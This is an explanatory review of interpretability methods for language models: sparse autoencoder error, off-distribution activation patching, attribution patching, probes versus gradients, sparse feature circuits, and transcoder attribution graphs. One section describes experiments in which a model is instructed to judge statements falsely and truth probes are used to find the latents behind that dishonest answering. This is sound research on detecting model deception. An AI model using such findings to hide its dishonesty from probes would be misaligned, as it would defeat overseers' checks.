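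Engels and colleagues then asked what the error consists of. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them, and tested on the rest. In most layers, the activation predicted 80–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. It predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE, so the error is far from random. Larger SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

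They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Linear error could include concepts that the SAE has not learned yet, so a larger dictionary should reduce it. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries did reduce linear error, but nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. This suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate the error. A more powerful encoding method cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

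The linear and nonlinear parts of one Gemma 2 9B SAE's error differed modestly when a new SAE was trained on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Adding either part of the error back to the original SAE's reconstruction recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to that part's size.

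Even the usual measure of how much error is left can mislead. Delisle and Tan studied models with massive activations, a few extremely large values that cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share w of the variance, then

total share unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × share unexplained in all other directions

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the other directions held only about 1/890 of the variance. The SAEs left 33% of that unexplained but explained 99.96% of the total variance.

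Other recent results also show that an SAE's reconstruction quality can be a poor guide to its causal usefulness. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than standard ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B and finds almost no correlation between reconstruction error and the error in predicting latents' joint effect from their separate effects.

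Removing the reconstruction error can improve predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions gave lower cross-entropy than the original activations. Adding back the part of the error aligned with the prediction lowered cross-entropy by a further 0.111, while adding back the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. Even when the altered model predicts better, it still differs from the original, which matters for a causal test.

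### Edited activations the model never produces

Even if the SAE has no error, the standard edit can also make an activation much longer. In the steering example, the length rises from about 2.1 to 6.1. If the model never produces activations that long without the edit, its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

A patched activation can fall outside the natural distribution even when each of its values stays within its usual range. Grant and colleagues imagine activations that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the disc. They show that for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some patch will produce a point outside the shape. In real models, they found measurable departures from the natural distribution for three common methods, including plain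 SAE reconstruction.

Zero-ablation can create such a combination too. Suppose the activation is (8, 0) and the SAE represents it with two latents of value 5, whose directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first latent leaves (4, −3), so the second coordinate changes from 0 to −3. Delisle and Tan found this pattern among the latents that reconstruct the dominant direction. They took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects in each of four models and removed only the part of each latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average ablation damage. The latents looked important largely because removing one left the others' perpendicular contributions uncancelled. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction is weaker, the latents that reconstruct it accounted for much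 less of the total ablation effect.

An unnatural activation can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One of its hidden units computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero on every natural input. They then add the average difference between the classes to two class-B activations, to turn them into class A. The first activation changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The hidden unit now has the value 0.5, and it alone causes the network to answer A. The network also answers A for the second activation, but through a unit that class A normally uses. Someone who checked only the answers would count both interventions as successes.

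Moving activations outside their natural distribution isn't always harmful. If later layers are insensitive to the direction of the change, the output stays the same and no false conclusion about the output follows. Harmless changes are hard to tell from harmful ones, however. Guo and colleagues prove that a model's ordinary activations and outputs don't determine how it responds to an edit in a direction along which those activations never vary, so two models could agree on every natural prompt and still respond differently to the edit. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions spanned by the observed activations. But they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which span at most 10 directions, so a larger sample might cover much more of the edit.

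Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can work through a dormant pathway, which can mislead researchers, but Wu and colleagues questioned whether this happens much in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable by adding hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They could then turn the pathways off to check whether an intervention had worked because of them.

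An edited activation's distance from natural ones did not work as a warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these false successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had more success when they reran each edited pass while forcing neurons in later layers to stay within the range seen on natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test separated false successes from genuine ones well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range (AUROC 0.82–1.00, where 0.5 is chance). When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

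They then applied the test to the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. The main exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. These results are only partly reassuring, because the test had detected 80–94% of false successes when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The experiments covered whole-activation patches, average differences and DAS, but not edits to SAE latents.

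Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to keep edited activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, this cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. The training lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not rule it out. Their more general advice is easier to apply to SAE latents, whose directions are already fixed before any edit. They recommend reporting how far the edit moves the activation from the natural distribution and repeating the test in different contexts.

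The second precaution matters even to someone who only wants to control the model, regardless of which pathway produces the result. In an extension of the small network, an edit that produces class A in one context produces an unrelated class C in another, where class C would not appear without the edit.

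## Which latents matter for a given behaviour?

An SAE has too many latents to test each one by intervention, so researchers usually rank them first and test only those near the top. Some rankings depend on when a latent is active, and others on an estimate of what would happen if its value changed. The two kinds of ranking often put different latents at the top.

### Ranking by activity

A researcher might want to know which latents make a model answer "True" rather than "False". She can run the model on many statements and correlate each latent's value with the logit difference between the two answers. She can also compare each latent's average value for the two answers. If a latent averages 1.8 when the model answers "True" and 0.3 when it answers "False", its class-mean difference is 1.5. A third option is to train a probe, which takes the dot product of the activation and a weight vector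 w. Because the activation is roughly a weighted sum of decoder directions, a latent with value z and direction d contributes about z(w·d) to the probe's output, so the size of w·d shows how heavily the probe weights that direction.

None of these scores requires an intervention. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best ones to steer.

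Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested probe weights directly in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly and applied a truth probe from earlier work. They then ranked the 16,384 latents of one SAE twice, once by the size of w·d and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. By chance, the expected overlap would be 0.6 latents, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

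Ablating latents that ranked high in both the probe and sensitivity rankings changed 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and random sets changed 1%. The sensitivity ranking has an advantage because it uses the same output that the ablations measured. But ablating the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output about five times as much as ablating the shared ones, so those ablations were not simply too weak to matter. Removing the shared latents did not make the model honest. On 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of which answer was correct.

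Part of the problem is that w·d doesn't account for how active a latent is. A latent that is inactive on these prompts may align perfectly with the probe, but ablating it has no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, their top 16 latents changed 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%.

### Attribution patching

A gradient can estimate a latent's indirect effect without a separate run. Write m(h) for the output measure as a function of the activation h, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Changing the latent from z to z′ moves the activation by (z′ − z)d, so the indirect effect is

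IE = m(h) − m(h + (z′ − z)d)

Let g be the gradient of m at h, which gives the slope of the measure in every direction. Over a short distance the measure changes roughly in line with this slope, so m(h + δ) ≈ m(h) + g·δ for a small edit δ. Substituting (z′ − z)d for δ gives

IE ≈ (z − z′)(g·d)

This is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation to exact patching. One backward pass produces g at every layer and token position. Each latent then needs only a dot product, summed over positions if it is active at several. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy put the total at two forward passes and one backward pass, however many candidates there are. The second forward pass supplies z′ from another prompt, so zero-ablation doesn't need it.

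The latent from the previous section has direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and value 2, and the activation is (1.3, 1.6). If the measure is five times the first coordinate, its gradient g is (5, 0), so g·d is 3. The estimated effect of zero-ablation is 2 × 3 = 6, which is exact because the measure is linear.

The neuron from the same example computes ReLU(h₁ − 1.25), where h₁ is the first coordinate. Its value is 0.05, so ablating the latent can lower it by at most 0.05. But its slope is 1, so attribution estimates a drop of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is 24 times the largest possible drop. Attribution can also underestimate an effect. If h₁ were 1.2, the slope would be zero and attribution would predict no effect from raising the latent by 1, although that edit would raise h₁ to 1.8 and turn the neuron on.

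Missed effects are the more serious mistake when attribution serves as a filter, because nobody tests the latents it leaves out. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two causes of such misses and proposed a modified version of attribution to reduce them. They still recommend exact patching for the remaining candidates.

### Integrated gradients

The estimate goes wrong because the slope changes between the original activation and the edited one. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the whole path:

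IE = (z − z′) ∫₀¹ g(h + t(z′ − z)d)·d dt

With the exact integral, this equals the indirect effect. In the ReLU example, h₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.1, and the slope is 1 only for the first 1/24 of the way. The average slope is therefore 1/24, and multiplying it by the change of 1.2 gives the correct 0.05. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points, S. Ten evenly spaced points starting at the original activation would give 0.12, which is still too high but a tenth of the first estimate.

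| Method | Passes per prompt for N latents |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | About N forward |
| Attribution patching | One or two forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients, separate path for each latent | About S × N forward and backward |
| Integrated gradients, all latents moved together | About S forward and backward |

Moving each latent along its own path is slower than exact patching, so it makes little sense if the only aim is to save computing time. Moving all the latents together takes much less time, but the scores then add up to the joint effect of changing all of them and need not match the effects of changing them one at a time.

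In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared these estimates with exact patching, mainly on attention heads and neurons. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 model-task combinations. Integrated gradients with ten points cut this error from 18% to 3% on a task in which GPT-2 must name the person who receives an object, but only from 52% to 41% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B.

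Most of the error came from nonlinearities later in the network, so the shape of the patched component's own response was a poor predictor of it. One attention head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution. Zhang and Wang also propose a correction based on second derivatives, but it needs at least two backward passes per component and so takes more compute than patching that component exactly.

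### Why activity does not determine effect

Guo and colleagues explain the mismatch between activity and effect with a small example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, so H = (X, X), where X varies between prompts. The output is the second coordinate, F = x₂. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, which implies that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output does not depend on that coordinate.

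The proof in the previous section implies that more data of the same kind would not help. The functions x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all equal X on every natural activation, but adding 1 to the first coordinate changes them by 1, 0 and 3. For these functions, the gradient gives the effect of the edit directly. If F = x₂, the gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with the edit (1, 0) is 0.

Real activations are rarely this extreme, but strong correlations are common. The paper roughly estimates the variance inflation factor, a standard measure of how much one predictor overlaps with the others. The estimate exceeded 10, a common warning threshold, for at least 96% of the selected latents in every model.

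Guo and colleagues split the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the average attribution into three parts. In the example above, the gap consists entirely of the omitted-variable term. Other parts of the activation vary with the quantity the probe uses, but the intervention does not change them. The omitted-variable term also covers edits at token positions the probe does not use.

Another part, the Stein residual, comes from curvature. A probe fits a line across prompts, while a gradient measures the slope at each prompt. If X is either −1 or 1 and the output is X³, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the local slope at both points is 3.

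The remaining part, the edit–gradient covariance, matters for ablation because the size of the edit depends on how active the latent was. Suppose X is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is X²/4, and the intervention sets X to 0. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so multiplying them gives an estimated change of −0.5. But the gradient is 0 when X is 0 and 1 when X is 2, so the two attributions are 0 and −2, with an average of −1.

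In that last case, ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average, as the probe predicts. The attribution is too large because the curve flattens towards zero. The decomposition explains why a probe differs from a first-order estimate, but only interventions can show which is more accurate.

### Probes and gradients on four models

Guo and colleagues made that comparison with one residual-stream SAE for each of four models. Their eleven tasks covered factual recall (capitals in two formats, languages, birthplaces and occupations), antonyms, last letters, completing a pattern from examples, identifying who receives an object, addition and subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to evaluate them. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They calculated effects only among prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would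 mostly have picked up differences between answers.

The latents were first selected with FDFI, a statistical importance test that uses only activations and outputs. The table compares each selected latent's attribution with its probe coefficient for the same small steering edit. It also shows how often the gradient and the probe predicted the correct sign when a single latent was ablated on a single prompt.

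| Model | Latent–task pairs | Median attribution, relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe coefficients were typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attributions, excluding the antonym task, which had too few comparable prompts. Noise in the coefficients does not explain the gap. In a simulation where noise was the only cause, the median ratio of attribution to coefficient was between 7% and 23%, depending on the model, compared with the roughly 3% to 5% observed.

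The sign comparison is biased against the probe because it counts a prediction of zero as a disagreement. The probe used only the final token position, so it predicted exactly zero whenever a latent was inactive there. About 30% of the selected latents in the two Gemma models, and 37% in GPT-2, had a clear attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero. Probes that averaged over all positions largely avoided these near-zero predictions, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

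The gradient predicted the direction of ablation's effects more accurately than their size. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

For very small steering edits, the attribution matched the measured response almost perfectly. At a displacement equal to the latent's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its size for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times the maximum, the share was 65–74% for those pairs and 39–60% for latents selected by probe coefficient.

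Attribution's rankings also got worse as steering became stronger. Across 28 combinations of model and task, attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering response first in all 28 at one standard deviation, in 16 at one maximum activation, and in only 5 at five times the maximum, where random choice would average 3.3. Attribution is therefore a good way to choose latents for ablation or gentle steering, but the effects of strong steering need to be tested directly.

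They also used several rules to choose sets of up to ten latents and ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Their effects were also larger than those of sets chosen by class-mean difference in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23, although the average advantage over FDFI could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because the attribution sets were chosen to maximise the predicted effect.

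### Input scores and output scores

Attribution needs a particular behaviour to measure. But someone who wants to make a model write about hair may have only a latent's label, which usually describes the text that activates the latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores that separate what activates a latent from what it promotes.

Both start with the logit lens, which passes a decoder direction straight to the model's output step and lists the 20 tokens that it would promote most. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent is most active that also appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers steer the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," by ten times the value of the most active latent. They then find the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

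P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P after steering minus P before. With a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is mostly a change in probability.

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show how input and output scores can differ. One in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another in layer 22, whose listed tokens are forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength makes the model write a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

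Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, and output scores were high in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both. Very few latents scored high on both, and these often promoted words that go with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering a latent for "contact" produced "lenses".

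Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled the number of concept-related tokens in steered text, from 0.5–0.6 per passage to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular, since the researchers counted tokens from the same lists they had used to compute the score. In a stricter test on AxBench, a steering benchmark, a language model judged whether the text expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. Filtering raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

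The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the lower scores that AxBench originally reported for SAEs. In the paper's own runs, the gain was 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the evaluation, so the higher averages cover only the concepts that had a suitable latent. The output score is useful for avoiding latents that won't steer, but it doesn't identify replacements for them.

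### The same latent in different contexts

A latent with a high output score on one neutral prompt may not have the same effect on other prompts. Its decoder direction is fixed, but later layers can respond to it differently depending on the rest of the prompt.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether removing a latent has a consistent effect across contexts. They used ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They removed each latent they tested in up to 64 contexts, recorded how all the logits changed each time, and compared the directions of these changes. The changes all point the same way if removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" and little else, but they are nearly perpendicular if it lowers "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. The runs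 with and without the latent both used the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, so the results describe a slightly altered model.

The study covered two groups of latents. The concept-like group came from a method that searches for latents to swap in order to change a city's country without changing its other attributes. The function-like group came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt: copying from a random sequence, matching words to arbitrary labels, applying rules about invented words, and translating from examples. Translation also draws on knowledge of vocabulary, so it was treated as a mixed case. A latent was included in the function-like group only if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across different sets of prompts. The two groups shared no latents.

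The researchers chose the function-like latents only by when they were active, but ablating the chosen sets reduced accuracy more than ablating similarly active random sets for every task and SAE. Ablating nine chosen TopK latents together reduced accuracy on the word-matching task from 100% to 18%, while ablating random sets left it at 94% on average. For ReLU latents on the copying task, the difference was only under 3 percentage points. Activity can therefore be a good way to find candidates if a controlled ablation follows.

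Hardly any latents in either group had a consistent effect on the logits. The table counts only latents with enough data to analyse. "Low-dimensional" means that a few directions could describe some structure in the changes.

| Latents | Analysed | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| Concept-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
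| Concept-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |
| Function-like, all SAEs and tasks | 239 | 3 | 3 (1%) |

Most of the others had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for. The difference between the groups is large, but "concept-like" is a loose label. For a single attribute, the search selected 12,900 ReLU latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, and it is hard to believe that they all represent countries. The exact counts also depend on the thresholds for each pattern, and the study covers only one layer of one small model.

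A latent can play the same role in a task across prompts even if its effect on the logits varies. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word may promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, where each is the correct answer. Its attribution score would be high on both prompts if computed for the correct answer, but not if computed for "apple". Adding the latent's direction at a fixed strength would also not reliably make the model say "apple".

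## Can latents serve as the nodes of a causal graph?

A ranking shows which latents matter for a behaviour, but not how they interact. To find that out, researchers build circuits, which are graphs of a small part of a network's computation. The nodes are components such as latents, and an edge means that one node directly affects another. The strongest case for latents as mediators comes from circuits that people can understand and that still reproduce the model's behaviour.

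### Building a sparse feature circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built causal graphs of SAE latents for two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used SAEs for the output of every attention block and MLP, and for the residual stream after every layer. For Pythia, they also used one for the token embeddings.

Each node in the graph is either one latent or one whole error term, at one token position. Keeping the error terms leaves the model's output unchanged.

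They then ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and estimated each node's indirect effect on the choice of verb. They used integrated gradients with ten points because plain attribution underestimated the effects in the earliest layers. They averaged the estimates over the pairs and kept every node whose average effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value.

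An edge needs a narrower measure. It should count only the part of node u's effect that passes directly to a later node d, so the calculation holds all nodes between them fixed:

edge(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u′ − u)

Suppose the other sentence lowers u by 2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 3 to the output measure m. The edge from u to d then has a weight of −2 × 0.5 × 3 = −3. A second threshold removes weak edges.

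### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the measure for the full model, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(∅) for the model with all nodes set to their averages. A perfect faithfulness score is 1. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, so its ideal score is 0. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 2.0 in the full model and 0 with all nodes set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives 1.5 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.1.

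Marks and colleagues recovered most of the behaviour on held-out sentences with about 100 latent nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma. When they used neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to recover half. Ablating a few nodes from the latent circuits eliminated the behaviour, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These scores cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the earliest nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

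The comparison also favours latents because each error node is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than a neuron. When the researchers removed the residual-stream error nodes, the circuits could no longer recover most of the behaviour. Removing the error nodes of the attention blocks and MLPs reduced performance less.

The gap in size has since closed, as the first section described. Part of Arora and colleagues' improvement came from RelP, an attribution method that replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when it computes gradients. It needs one backward pass instead of ten, and the final tests still use the original model. RelP also slightly improved results for SAEs on MLP outputs, but not for those on the residual stream. The better argument for latents is now their interpretability. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's latents as clearly more interpretable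 than its neurons, and the latents in the circuits as more interpretable than random ones.

### Agreement across a relative clause

In "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb has to agree with "girls" although "teacher" is closer. Marks and colleagues found two pathways for this agreement in both models. Both begin with latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these lead to latents that promote matching verbs in general. In the other, latents that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help move the subject's number to the clause's last word, where the model has to predict the verb. Gemma also has latents that stay active from a noun to the end of its noun phrase and track the noun's number.

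Much of the same circuit handles prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars". This is some evidence that the mechanism is general, because the two constructions have different grammar.

To keep the number of latents manageable, the researchers chose a threshold that left 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Shi and colleagues point out that these circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. In the example above, that would reduce the logit difference from 2.0 to 0.42, making "are" about 1.5 times as probable as "is" instead of 7.4 times. The high faithfulness scores therefore come from larger circuits than the ones people have labelled.

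### Removing gender from a classifier

A circuit can also help change a model. Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted signal from a classifier without needing data that separates it from the wanted signal.

They trained classifiers on the two models' activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well using profession or gender. They then found a circuit for each classifier and looked at the examples that most activate each latent and the words it promotes. They judged 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit irrelevant to profession, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still ablated.

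The table shows accuracies in percent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy should be close to 50. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
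| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
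| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier that receives only the activation's similarity to a list of named concepts. It is a strong baseline for Gemma, but less so for Pythia. The neuron baseline did poorly even with the advantage of balanced labels, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession. Here too, "neuron" meant any coordinate, so the test doesn't show how well neurons inside the MLP would have done.

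The retraining result is good evidence for the latents' labels as a group. Gender still predicted every training label perfectly, so the classifier could have relearned to use gender if that information had remained easy to use. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit. The retrained classifier predicted profession with 95.0% accuracy with only three of Gemma's 46 latents remaining, so it probably relied heavily on information outside the original circuit.

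### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP transforms it. If one latent lies before an MLP and another after it, the effect of the first on the second passes through thousands of neurons and changes from prompt to prompt. An edge in a sparse feature circuit therefore applies only to inputs like those used to measure it.

Transcoders avoid this problem by imitating the MLP. They have the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but they read the MLP's input and learn to predict its output:

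L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ S(z)

When a transcoder replaces the MLP, a latent adds its decoder direction d, scaled by its value, to the residual stream, and a later latent reads that stream through its encoder row e. The weight of their direct connection is e·d, which is the same for every prompt. If the first latent has a value of 2 and e·d is 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of the second.

Transcoder latents seem at least as interpretable as SAE latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that 41 of 50 transcoder latents were interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input. The difference is too small to mean much. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. They were more interpretable than SAEs that degraded the model's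 predictions by the same amount.

Models often strengthen the same information in several layers, which gives a chain of near-identical latents. To shorten these chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to that point:

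ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) z(1) + W(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Anthropic researchers trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million latents respectively. When they replaced all of the small model's MLPs with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right, and left out easy ones on which it was more than 80% confident.

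The result depends heavily on the prompts and on how much of the model is replaced. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts from the paper's own narrow set of tasks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer's accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at all token positions. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved similarly.

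### Attribution graphs

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The only remaining nonlinearities are the latents' thresholds.

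The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed. The match therefore isn't evidence that the transcoder is right. It also holds only for that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, because the errors would differ on another prompt.

An attribution graph shows the computation in this model. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t is s's value times the total weight of all direct paths between them, including those through the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

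Even then a graph can have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group latents by hand into "supernodes". For example, when the model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. All three promote words beginning with D, so the researchers combine them into one supernode.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents detect that the numbers end in 6 and 9. These activate latents for that combination, which then activate latents for sums ending in 5. A parallel pathway estimates the sum, and the two pathways together produce 95.

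Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets anyone make such graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring them.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention but omits the more interesting fact that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". They found that this omission made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

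The error nodes have no incoming edges, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. In one example, the model refused a malware request that was written with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

An ordinary graph also omits inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that make it more likely to say it can't answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. If the suppression succeeds, the suppressed latents don't appear in the graph. A researcher can find them by comparing a familiar name with an invented one, but must first suspect that they matter.

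### Checking the graph against the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing latents in that model. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place, while the pathway for the sum's rough size stayed mostly intact. But when they reversed the latents for 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

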